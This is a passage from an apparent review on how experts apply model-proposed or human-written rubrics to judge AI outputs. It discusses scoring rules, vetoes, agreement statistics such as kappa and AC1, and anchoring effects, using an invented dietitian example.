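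In a second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course, which is closer to filling in a rubric. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can draw attention to the wrong standards, while evaluating many attributes can make all the options look middling because each has something for it and something against it. A dietitian who works through 25 criteria might lose sight of the one fault that makes an answer useless.

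Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) propose that people who give reasons put more weight on attributes that sound plausible and less on those that had been guiding them. A model-proposed list of criteria could have the same effect, since models are good at producing criteria that sound plausible. Wilson and colleagues also acknowledge that someone might regard the resulting attitudes as better informed.

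These results apply only partly to rubrics. The students weren't experts, and a dietitian has a professional vocabulary for what she notices. The students also made an overall choice after giving their reasons, which could distort it, whereas a rubric adds up the scores by a fixed rule.

Wilson and Schooler's results don't show that experts should simply trust their first impressions. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* tested a related idea, that people make better complex choices after being distracted. Participants did no better after distraction, and their immediate decisions were better than chance.

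Royce Sadler, who studies university assessment, argued against grading with preset criteria in a 2009 article. A teacher's overall view of an essay sometimes conflicts with the total of its scores on separate criteria, and Sadler thought the overall view was often more trustworthy. He argued that any preset list is a small selection from the many criteria that could matter, that the criteria overlap, and that adding up scores can't represent how the qualities of a piece of work combine. Some criteria become relevant only because of what a particular piece contains. A dietitian wouldn't normally list "Doesn't recommend a supplement that interferes with the patient's medication" as a criterion, but she would fail an answer that recommended one.

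Dawes's results are fairly good evidence against the complaint about adding up scores, at least where there is an outcome to predict. They don't resolve the complaint about which criteria are selected, which is probably more serious for AI outputs, as criteria drift suggests.

### Consistency and the right to contest a verdict

Even if criteria capture only part of what an expert knows, they can make her verdicts fairer. Goldberg notes that boredom, fatigue and distraction affect a clinician's judgements, so the same case can get different verdicts on different days. Reviewers who judge a case as a whole are also tempted to make exceptions. Dawes gives the example of an admissions committee that accepts a student with low scores because of a special talent, and so rejects someone with higher scores who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. Similarly, if a dietitian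 reviewing 40 answers gives one extra credit for its reassuring tone, she should check the tone of the other 39.

People can also contest explicit criteria. If an answer fails because it "gives no daily fluid target", the chatbot's developer can point to the sentence that gives one, or argue that the criterion doesn't belong in the rubric. The developer can do neither if told only that the answer felt wrong. Dawes once proposed that his university use a points system to share out cuts to fellowships, and colleagues told him that he couldn't systematise human judgement. Six months later they adopted such a system because they realised they couldn't defend cuts based on intuition.

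This protection works only if the criteria decided the verdict. If the dietitian decides first and then scores each line to match, a successful challenge to one line will lead her to find fault with another. Still, consistency and openness to challenge are reasons to use criteria even if the claim about tacit judgement is mostly wrong.

### Knowledge that stayed in the workshop

The study by Johnson and colleagues shows how much explicit criteria can leave out even when people develop them carefully. The researchers held hour-long online workshops with ten blind and low-vision people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each community discussed two objects that mattered to it, such as the guide cane, the mridangam (a drum) and the Kasavu saree (a white and gold garment). Participants looked at AI-generated images and real photographs, said whether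 each was fit to represent the object, and explained why. They then listed the most important criteria. The researchers turned their responses into yes-or-no rubrics, and an image passed only if it met every criterion.

GPT-4o's criteria for the same objects included some clear mistakes. Its list for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille, required a screen, which a blind person can't use. Its list for the mridangam left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone. Participants often judged an object by imagining how they would use it, which may be why they noticed these mistakes. For the saree, GPT-4o's list largely matched the community's.

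The community rubrics matched the majority verdict on over 80% of the workshop images, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had built the rubrics from those same verdicts. The mridangam rubric reached 88% by rejecting all 16 images, including the two that most participants had accepted. Any rubric that rejected every image would have scored the same, however bad its criteria.

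The final criteria omit some knowledge that participants had put into words. Blind participants consistently preferred pictures of notetakers with braille keyboards, but the final criterion also accepts an ordinary keyboard. The researchers also left out points participants disagreed on, such as whether a cane with red tape was acceptable. A gap in a rubric can therefore result from an editor's decision rather than the limits of what experts can say.

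To see whether the written criteria were enough by themselves, a colleague who hadn't taken part in the workshops applied each rubric to 50 new images. The person who had run the workshops and created the rubric did the same.

| Object | Images that the rubric's creator passed | Agreement on the final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 0.64 |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 0.88 |
| Pallanguzhi (a board game) | 18% | 0.92 |
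| Mridangam | 10% | 0.94 |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 0.94 |
| Chundan Vallam (a racing boat) | 0% | 1.00 |

Agreement was high partly because so few images passed. When nearly every image fails on some criterion, two people can disagree about several criteria and still reach the same verdict. The rubric's creator and the outsider agreed on the overall verdict for 94% of the sarees, but on only 58% when judging whether a saree had "heavy embellishment". The outsider thought this criterion ruled out any embellishment. The creator remembered that participants had been happy with a decorated border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree.

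Better wording would fix some of these disagreements. One criterion required a cane to have white "sections", and the outsider looked for at least two, so "at least one white section" would have been clearer. Other criteria, such as whether a cane's pattern was too decorative, depended on examples that the rubric's creator had seen participants accept or reject. The outsiders may also have known less about the objects, so the study can't separate the effect of missing the workshops from that of having less expertise. It used one pair of people per object, and the outputs were images.

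The problem could be worse when a model proposes the criteria. When two reviewers disagree about "heavy embellishment", they can ask the person who wrote it what the workshop participants meant. If a model proposes that dietary advice be "realistic", there was no workshop, and each dietitian will interpret the word from her own experience. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving annotators example images and guidance on borderline cases. For the Crohn's question, a dietitian could attach two short answers to the criterion, one that she considers just realistic enough and one that just falls short.

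## How experts apply the criteria and how their verdicts are measured

Once a dietitian has settled on her list of criteria, she scores each answer on every criterion and combines the scores into a verdict. The scoring format and the rule for combining scores can change which answers pass. A clinic may then check her work by having a colleague score the same answers. Depending on which statistic the clinic uses to measure agreement, the same two reviewers can look unreliable or nearly perfect. Nearly all the studies of these steps used criteria written by people, so the evidence is about checklists in general.

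### Scoring one answer

Suppose a chatbot answers the Crohn's question by recommending oatmeal, bananas, oily fish and eight glasses of water a day, warning against alcohol and fried food, and promising fewer cramps and more energy. In one sentence it advises the woman to eat less fibre when her symptoms flare up, and it ends by telling her she can stop taking her prescribed medicine once the diet is working. The answer, criteria and points are invented, and none of this is dietary advice.

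| Criterion | Points | What the dietitian marks in the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names foods to eat more of | 3 | "oatmeal, bananas and oily fish" | Yes: 3 |
| Names foods to avoid | 3 | "alcohol and fried food" | Yes: 3 |
| Separates advice for a flare-up from advice for calmer periods | 4 | One sentence about fibre, with no foods named | Partly: 2 |
| Describes benefits to look for | 2 | "fewer cramps and more energy" | Yes: 2 |
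| Gives a daily fluid target | 2 | "eight glasses of water" | Yes: 2 |
| Uses plain wording | 1 | The whole answer | Yes: 1 |
| Tells her to ask her doctor about any supplement it recommends | 2 | No supplement recommended | Not applicable |
| Tells her to stop taking prescribed medicine | −10 | The last sentence | Yes: −10 |

The marked passages let a colleague check most of these scores in seconds. A "no" for a missing item is harder to check because there is no passage to mark, so the colleague has to reread the whole answer.

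It is fairer to leave a criterion marked "not applicable" out of both the points earned and the points available. If the dietitian counts the supplement criterion as a pass, the answer gains two points it hadn't earned, and if she counts it as a fail, the answer loses two points for leaving out a warning it didn't need.

Reviewers can also disagree about whether a criterion applies. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), which had experts rate people's skills from their conversations, included this decision in its measure of agreement. The experts agreed only moderately, even after several rounds of calibration. A study that drops every "not applicable" rating before measuring agreement would miss this kind of disagreement.

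### Penalties and vetoes

With penalties, the weighted average becomes:

score = 100 × (points earned − penalties) / (points available from the criteria that apply)

The answer earns 13 of 15 points, which would give it a score of 87, but the penalty for the advice about medicine reduces this to 3 of 15, or 20. If the clinic's pass mark is 60, the answer fails, as it should.

But the result depends on the length of the list. Suppose the proposing model had added 15 more reasonable criteria worth one point each, such as a clear layout and a polite tone, and the answer met them all. It would then score 18/30, or 60, and pass while still telling the woman to stop her medicine. The longer list has 23 criteria, about as many as *Rubricon* produced for each health question.

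An answer that meets every positive criterion but incurs a penalty of p points scores 100 × (1 − p/P), where P is the total number of points available. A 10-point penalty reduces this score to 33 when P is 15, but only to 80 when P is 50. Adding minor criteria to a list therefore weakens its penalties unless the penalties increase too.

Rewording the penalty as a positive criterion makes things worse. If "Doesn't tell her to stop taking prescribed medicine" is worth 10 points, nearly every answer gets them for avoiding one mistake. On the original list, the dangerous answer's score would then rise from 20 to 52 (13/25).

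Under a *veto*, an answer that contains a particular error fails, whatever its other scores. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar rule in one of its scoring schemes. Six physicians judged answers to patients' questions one sentence at a time, and a single incorrect sentence failed the whole answer on correctness. In the same scheme, an answer needed only one good sentence to pass on relevance, and likewise on warning about risks.

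A veto lets one mistaken mark decide the verdict. If a reviewer wrongly applies each of five vetoes to 2% of harmless answers, and her mistakes are independent, she will fail almost 10% of harmless answers (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096). Vetoes are therefore best kept for the few errors that no strength elsewhere in the answer could make up for. Telling a patient to stop her medicine is probably such an error, but leaving out a fluid target isn't.

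### Yes-or-no items and graded scales

The flare-up criterion uses a graded scale because the answer only partly meets it. A yes-or-no item would force the dietitian to give the one vague sentence about fibre full credit or none. She could split the criterion into two yes-or-no items, one for mentioning flare-ups and one for naming suitable foods. This would keep the partial credit and record what was missing, but lengthen the list.

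A finer rating scale doesn't always add information. In a study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians rated whole answers on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". The researchers then merged the ratings into three levels because distinctions such as "agree" versus "partially agree" had added variability but no useful information.

Yes-or-no items can also hide differences between errors. An answer fails "Gives a correct fluid target" whether it gives the wrong target or none, although a wrong target may do more harm. *Consultation Checklists* (2022), a protocol for evaluating medical notes, has reviewers mark separately whether each item is present, whether it is correct, and whether it is critical, non-critical or irrelevant. Reviewers agreed with each other more than under an earlier protocol, but the comparison is only approximate because the studies used different data and different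 numbers of reviewers.

### Fixed lists and lists selected for each question

If a clinic uses one fixed list of criteria for every question, many criteria won't apply, like the one about supplements. RubricsTree, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed at Google to evaluate personal health chatbots, instead selects from a store of over 100 yes-or-no criteria. Eight health researchers and engineers and one physician curated the store by reviewing about 4,000 real user questions and deciding how to word and organise the criteria.

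The criteria form a tree, with broad abilities at the top and individual checks at the bottom. For each question, a language model starts at the top and follows only the branches that seem relevant. Each branch divides its weight equally among the branches or checks directly below it. If one of two top-level branches contains two checks and the other ten, each check in the first is worth 1/4 of the total and each check in the second 1/20. A safety check can therefore lose weight just because someone adds more checks beside it.

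Zhang and colleagues compared the system's scores with those of six experts, one of them a physician. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores match (1 is perfect), was 0.876, compared with 0.291 for an earlier method that scored answers holistically. These figures measure how well an automatic evaluator matched experts, not whether experts would judge better with a selected list. The earlier method had neither selection nor yes-or-no criteria, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The expert panel was only "mostly disjoint" from the panel that curated the criteria, and the same physician apparently served on both.

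Selection can also leave out a check that the question needs. The model's selections matched experts' labels 80.6% of the time, but that figure also counts irrelevant criteria the model correctly left out, so it doesn't show how often the model missed a relevant one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system may miss rare criteria that matter for safety. A reviewer with a fixed list would at least see the line about medicine, even when it seems unlikely to matter. A clinic could get most of the benefit of both approaches by selecting the ordinary criteria for each question and keeping the vetoes on every list.

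### Reviewing whole answers or single sentences

None of the studies cited so far measures how experts' agreement or reviewing time changes when a model proposes the criteria. The closest is by Bologna and colleagues, who chose the criteria themselves and varied how much of an answer physicians rated at a time. They used 100 patient questions, each with one answer from a physician and two from language models. Three physicians judged each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. They rated answers both as a whole and one sentence at a time, for up to six sentences.

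Agreement in this table is corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect. The ranges reflect two ways of scoring the sentence ratings.

| | Whole answer | One sentence at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Agreement on communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |
| Average time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |

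Physicians agreed more on correctness when they rated single sentences, probably because they could check one claim at a time. They agreed less on relevance, perhaps because relevance depends on the whole answer. Agreement on risks was low whether they rated sentences or whole answers. Bologna and colleagues suggest this is because reviewers have to think about what the answer should have mentioned, and they propose trying risk checklists. A model-proposed checklist might help most with risks, though only with the warnings it includes.

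Whether reviewers rated whole answers or single sentences also affected which answers did well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the physician-written answers averaged 0.78 for correctness when reviewers rated them whole and 0.99 when they rated single sentences. These answers were shorter than the models' answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that reviewers had mistaken length for quality.

At these speeds, a dietitian would need about 2.7 hours to rate 40 whole answers, or 5.1 hours to rate them sentence by sentence. Rating only three sentences per answer took about as long as rating the whole answer and gave results similar to rating six. However, sampling can miss rare errors. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer tells the patient to stop her medicine, a random sample of three sentences has a five-in-eight chance of missing it.

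### Measuring agreement

*Inter-rater agreement* is how often reviewers give the same verdict. Suppose two dietitians each pass or fail the same 100 answers:

| | Second dietitian passes | Second dietitian fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First dietitian passes** | 90 | 4 |
| **First dietitian fails** | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92% of the answers. But each of them passes 94%, so they would often agree even if one gave out her verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for this, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that they have the same form:

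corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects the agreement between two reviewers for the agreement expected if each kept her own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. With pass rates of 94%, both would pass an answer with probability 0.94 × 0.94 and both would fail it with probability 0.06 × 0.06, so chance agreement is about 0.887. With observed agreement of 0.92, kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

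**Gwet's AC1** assumes reviewers agree by chance only when they are guessing, and that they guess less when nearly all the verdicts are the same. For two possible verdicts, it estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average pass rate. Here q is 0.94, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.113. With observed agreement of 0.92, AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

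The difference arises because failures are rare. If the dietitians had agreed on 46 passes and 46 failures and disagreed on the other eight, with each passing four, kappa and AC1 would both be 0.84. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that kappa tends to become misleading when one outcome makes up more than 60% of the results, and recommends a measure such as AC1 instead. A chatbot good enough for a clinic to consider would probably pass more than 60% of the time.

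According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Gwet objects that kappa's estimate of chance agreement can be anywhere from 0 to 1, when it shouldn't exceed 0.5. This criticism seems right, but the low kappa still reflects a real problem. Of the ten answers that at least one dietitian failed, both failed only two. The dietitians mostly disagreed about which answers were bad, which matters if the review is meant to catch bad answers, and an AC1 of 0.91 would hide this. Reporting the full table along with either statistic would show the disagreement.

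### Scientists judging reviews of Nature-family papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found the same effect among real experts. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Human peer reviewers had written some of the criticisms and AI systems the rest. The researchers, not a model, set the three dimensions on which the scientists judged each criticism. The scientists first decided whether the criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance on a three-level scale, and if it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the evidence for it was sufficient.

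Two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms. Their agreement on correctness was as follows:

| Author of the criticism | Number | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| AI reviewer | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |

If the two scientists rejected criticisms at the same rate, the figures imply that both rejected about 2% of human-written criticisms and disagreed on 15%. For AI-written criticisms, both rejected about 7% and disagreed on 12%. They were therefore much better at agreeing on which AI-written criticisms were wrong than on which human-written ones were. Kappa reflects this difference, but AC1 barely does. Kim and colleagues mainly report AC1 and call values above 0.8 "almost perfect", a label from a scale for kappa that *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes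 as inappropriate for AC1.

The scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on correctness, a yes-or-no item, but only 59.9% of the time on significance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was slightly higher for significance (0.31, against 0.28), because reviewers agree by chance less often when they spread their ratings over three levels. Raw percentages can therefore exaggerate the advantage of yes-or-no items over graded scales.

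### Where physicians disagree

Experts still disagree when criteria are yes-or-no. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians had decided whether an answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, and 77% of all their verdicts were that the criterion was met. If every case is treated as having two reviewers, these figures correspond to a kappa of about 0.36 and an AC1 of about 0.65.

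Most of the disagreement between physicians was specific to individual cases. They agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and ignoring the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. The choice of criterion explained at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, so a few bad criteria did not cause most of it.

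Unclear questions may be a fixable cause of disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. For example, the woman in the Crohn's question doesn't say what medicine she takes, so two dietitians might assume different things and reach different verdicts on the same advice. Adding such details to the scenario would help, but probably not much, since ambiguity and missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

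### When agreement rises and validity falls

All these statistics compare reviewers with one another. They don't measure *validity*, which is how well the verdicts track the quality the reviewers are trying to judge. A shared list of criteria can raise agreement while lowering validity.

Suppose six of 40 answers tell the woman to stop taking her medicine and the other 34 are acceptable. Two dietitians judge each answer as a whole. The first fails five of the dangerous answers and three acceptable ones. The second fails four of the same five dangerous answers and three different acceptable ones. They then score the answers using a list of criteria that doesn't mention medicine. If they follow it strictly, both pass all six dangerous answers, and both fail the same two acceptable ones for not naming foods to avoid.

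| | Overall judgement | Incomplete list |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 82.5% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 1 |
| AC1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Dangerous answers that each dietitian fails | 5 and 4 of 6 | 0 and 0 of 6 |
| Correct verdicts | 90% and 87.5% | 80% and 80% |

Correcting for chance doesn't help, because both reviewers make the same mistakes. The list also removes a useful warning, because it leaves the dietitians with no disagreements to discuss after the second review. In the first review, they disagreed about one of the dangerous answers, and discussing it could have drawn attention to the advice about medicine.

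Real dietitians might notice the dangerous sentence and fail the answer despite the list. The example assumes they don't, and it doesn't show how often they would. In *RubricBench*, however, people were much less accurate with model-written rubrics than with human-written ones.

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, five model judges scored news summaries, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, also rewrote the parts of the rubric on which the five disagreed most. After the rewrite, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that works for more than two reviewers, but their correlation with expert ratings hardly changed (−0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting randomly chosen parts of the rubric produced little of the gain in agreement but left the judges slightly closer to the human ratings, although that difference could be due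 to chance.

Rewriting a criterion can remove an ambiguity but give the criterion a meaning the experts didn't intend. For example, if a list defines "realistic" dietary advice as advice that names foods sold in any supermarket, two dietitians will easily agree on whether a diet meets the definition, even if nobody could follow that diet during a flare-up.

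## How proposed criteria change what reviewers notice

In the invented example above, two dietitians passed six dangerous answers because they strictly followed an incomplete list. The closest real test of how a list affects human reviewers is a small study in *RubricBench*, in which two annotators judged 100 pairs of answers twice. They were right 92.0% of the time with human-written criteria and 61.0% of the time with Gemini's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

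Gemini also judged these pairs and was right 83.0% of the time with the human criteria and 54.0% with its own. People beat Gemini by nine points with the human criteria and by seven with the generated ones. The choice of criteria mattered much more than the choice of judge, since both people and Gemini lost about 30 points when they switched from the human criteria to the generated ones.

These figures are weaker evidence about attention than they seem, because the annotators had to judge by the list. An annotator who saw a serious flaw that no criterion mentioned presumably had to ignore it. The 61% therefore shows what happens when reviewers follow a poor list, but it doesn't measure how often a poor list stops them from noticing something.

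The study also had no condition in which annotators worked without a list, so it shows that the human criteria were better than Gemini's, but not that Gemini's were worse than no list. If the annotators would have scored 80% unaided, Gemini's criteria made them much worse, but if they would have scored 60%, the criteria made almost no difference. Gemini-3-Flash's own criteria made little difference to its accuracy on the full benchmark, but the effect on people might be different.

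The pairs were also chosen to be hard, so a bad list does more harm than it would on ordinary outputs. A subject expert might have objected to the list more often than these annotators did. With 100 pairs, sampling error alone gives the 61% a range of about 51% to 71%. *RubricBench* doesn't report which list the annotators used first, and they may have remembered some pairs when they used the second list.

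A proposed list of criteria could change a reviewer's verdict in four ways. It could draw her attention to the matters it names and away from the rest. Its wording could frame the question she answers about each matter. Its length and order could suggest how much each matter counts. It could also look so complete that she doesn't think to add anything. The evidence for these effects varies a lot in strength, and much of it is older than language models.

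### Matters the list leaves out

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how well people allow for gaps in a list. They showed participants a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into branches. The full diagram had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism, and a last branch for all other problems. Some participants saw this version, and others saw one that lacked three of the branches. Both groups imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

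People with the shorter diagram should move the cases from its missing branches to "all other problems". For example, if people with the full diagram put 40 cases under the three branches that the shorter one omits and 5 under "all other problems" (invented numbers), people with the shorter diagram should put 45 under "all other problems". The participants put too few there, and *Fault Trees* concludes that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out".

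Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this shortfall, which they call availability, ambiguity and credibility. Roughly, people may not think of the missing causes, may fit them under one of the branches they can see, or may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. All three could apply to a dietitian with a proposed list. She might not think of fluids, might treat advice about drinking as part of "Names foods to eat more of", or might assume that a model trained on so much medical text wouldn't have left out anything important.

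Participants in the fault-tree study estimated how often things go wrong without inspecting a car. The study is therefore better evidence that people overestimate how complete a list is than that they overlook a flaw in front of them. A dietitian can read the whole answer, including the sentence telling the woman to stop her medicine, whether or not the list mentions medicine.

But people can look at something obvious without noticing it when their attention is on another task, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. In the last case they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists (83%) didn't notice it, although eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight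 at it.

A gorilla has no medical meaning, but other experiments have used findings that do. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five studies of the effect in radiology, some of which used clinically relevant surprises such as a large breast mass. The review also notes that after noticing one abnormality in an image, radiologists can be less likely to notice others. If reading text works the same way, a list that leads a dietitian to a missing fluid target could make her less likely to find the dangerous sentence further down.

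Training doesn't reliably protect people from missing things they aren't looking for. Skilled basketball players are more likely than novices to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through a basketball game, according to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*. Four of 24 radiologists noticed a gorilla in scans they examined, while none of the novices did. But the same article argues in its subtitle that "expertise can increase inattentional blindness".

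The radiologists had one thing to find, whereas a dietitian scoring with a rubric might have 25 things to check and so even less attention to spare. But she has to understand each sentence to score it, and it is hard to understand "you can stop taking your medicine" without reacting. The gorilla study suggests that experts focused on a specified search can miss something large, but we can't tell from it how often a dietitian would.

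### Wording, length and order

The wording of a criterion can determine what question the reviewer answers. A reviewer applying "Describes benefits to look for" checks whether the answer describes benefits, not whether they are real, so an answer that promises the woman a cure would pass. The dietitian would know the promise is false, but she would have nowhere to record that unless another criterion covered accuracy.

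The wording of criteria can even determine whether the same feature of an answer counts as a strength or a fault. In *RubricBench*'s savings question, an answer earned credit under the human criteria for asking for the missing interest rate, but lost credit under the model's criteria for giving no figure. This single example shows what a strict reading of the criteria implies, not how a person would react to the wording.

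In the fault-tree study, when Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people thought the problems it covered were more important. Adding detail had only small effects. This suggests that reviewers will think food is more important if a rubric has three lines about it instead of one, but that a longer description within a single line probably won't have the same effect.

Explicit weights and a fixed formula would remove some of this effect, because the dietitian wouldn't have to decide how much each line counts. But they wouldn't help if the model had set the weights in proportion to the number of lines. A reviewer who reads the list and then gives an overall judgement doesn't have this protection, and may remember that the answer did well on most of the lines.

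Model judges sometimes make this mistake visibly. One request in *RubricBench* was for a screenplay about a quarterback, and the human criteria required a real player from the National Football League. One answer was a screenplay about an invented player. The other named a real player but put him in college football and wasn't a screenplay. The judge marked both as failing the league requirement, then chose the first because it met four of the five criteria. That choice is defensible, since the league requirement couldn't separate the two answers, but counting criteria, as a tired human could easily do too, gives an essential requirement the same weight as any other.

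The order of the criteria may matter too, though there is little evidence for this. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The workers averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the other seven. If reviewers also speed up as they go down a list, the last criteria will get less care. But the workers may have become quicker with practice, and checking ten tables isn't the same as applying ten criteria to one text.

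### A list that looks complete

Reviewers can still add missing criteria if they think of them. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The LLM Effect* with four experts in international policy, who read transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India and listed the topics they found. Two experts first received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, and the other two worked without it. Topics aren't criteria, but both are categories that direct a reader's attention, so this study resembles the use of a proposed rubric more closely than most research on AI suggestions does.

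| | With GPT-4's list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Topics that each expert listed | 14 and 12 | 14 and 21 |
| Topics that both experts in the pair listed | 6 | 8 |
| Topics on the pair's combined list | 12 | 27 |

The combined lists exaggerate the difference. The pair without GPT-4's list kept every topic that either of them had found (14 + 21 − 8 = 27), while the other pair could have kept 20 but cut the list to 12. Only one of the four experts listed many more topics than the rest, and that person might have done so in either group. A longer list also isn't necessarily better. When all four experts met, they agreed on a final list of 20 topics.

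Experts who had GPT-4's list of topics mostly grouped or deleted them and seldom wrote new ones. They questioned the broad labels at first but became more comfortable with them over time. People who tried EvalGen behaved somewhat similarly, typically deleting some of the proposed criteria and adding one or two.

GPT-4's list covered 15 of the 20 final topics. The other five included "policing and surveillance" and "civil society advocacy", which the experts who worked without the list had considered important. Most of the five came up rarely in the interviews, but the experts firmly defended including "policing and surveillance". A dietitian should worry about rare but very important topics like this, since a chatbot might recommend stopping medicine in only one answer out of 40.

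GPT-4's 75% coverage is probably an overestimate, because two of the people who wrote the final list had started from GPT-4's list. The experts who received GPT-4's list also received transcripts in which GPT-4 had already labelled the passages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the suggested categories.

The effort involved may also discourage reviewers from adding criteria. Beck and colleagues required some of their workers to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected slightly fewer figures than those who only had to mark them wrong. Adding a criterion to a rubric takes more work than typing a number. A dietitian who adds one has to word it, weight it, and go back over every answer she has already scored, none of which is necessary if she accepts the list as it stands.

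### Suggested answers

In the second part of the study by Choi and colleagues, the same four experts assigned the 20 agreed topics to paragraphs in new transcripts. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another in which GPT-4 had already suggested labels. The list of topics stayed the same, so this part tested the effect of suggested labels rather than suggested topics.

The experts' agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.44 when they worked alone and 0.72 when they saw its labels. It was higher with the labels for every transcript and every expert. The experts also worked faster with the labels, averaging 225 words a minute instead of 96 (excluding one expert, who was interrupted). Some of the extra agreement may be legitimate, since GPT-4 could have pointed out topics the experts had missed. But if its labels had been as good as the 0.72 implies, the experts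 would have chosen more of them unprompted.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a similar pull towards suggestions, called *anchoring*, in medicine. Twenty-eight pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimates in view. In a regression predicting their second estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44.

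The figure of 0.44 probably overstates the anchoring. The AI's estimates and the experts' second estimates were both related to the true percentages, so they would have been correlated to some extent even if the experts had ignored the AI. A group that repeated the task without AI estimates would have shown how much of the 0.44 came from this.

AI suggestions can reduce experts' average error while making clinical decisions based on their estimates less accurate. With suggestions, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image. But one kind of DNA test requires tumour cells to make up at least 25% of the sample, and in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert moved to the AI's side of that threshold. The experts went from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times.

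The experiment by Beck and colleagues also tested AI-suggested answers rather than criteria. Every worker saw the suggestions, so the experiment can't show how they affected accuracy. Workers caught 82% of errors in which the AI had confused digits and about 77% of those in which it had taken a figure from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Few tables contained each kind of error, so some of this difference may reflect how hard those tables were.

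The 31% figure weakens the case that writing a criterion down makes reviewers attend to it. The online workers had the rules in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen, but seeing them didn't help much when applying them required understanding. Dietitians have far more relevant training than these workers, but they may still miss a lot when applying a criterion such as "Is realistic for someone in the middle of a flare-up".

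A clinic can't use the experiments on answers to estimate how large the effect of a proposed list would be. A criterion such as "Names foods to avoid" doesn't give a dietitian a verdict to move towards, as "40%" does for a pathologist. Some of the findings about people and conditions may still carry over. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts relied on the AI more under time pressure and less if they had more experience. Beck and colleagues found that workers with a favourable view of AI overlooked more of its errors. A rushed reviewer who trusts the proposing model is probably the most likely to accept its list unchanged.

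### When a list helps despite its gaps

An incomplete list can still be worth having if it helps the reviewer find enough of the flaws that it covers. A simple model shows how much is enough. Suppose that she finds a flaw with probability

- p if a criterion on her list covers it,
- q if she has a list but no criterion covers it, and
- q₀ if she has no list.

If the list covers a share c of the flaws in the outputs, the share that she finds is

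c × p + (1 − c) × q

Without a list, she finds q₀. The list therefore helps when c × p + (1 − c) × q is greater than q₀, which rearranges to

c > (q₀ − q) / (p − q)

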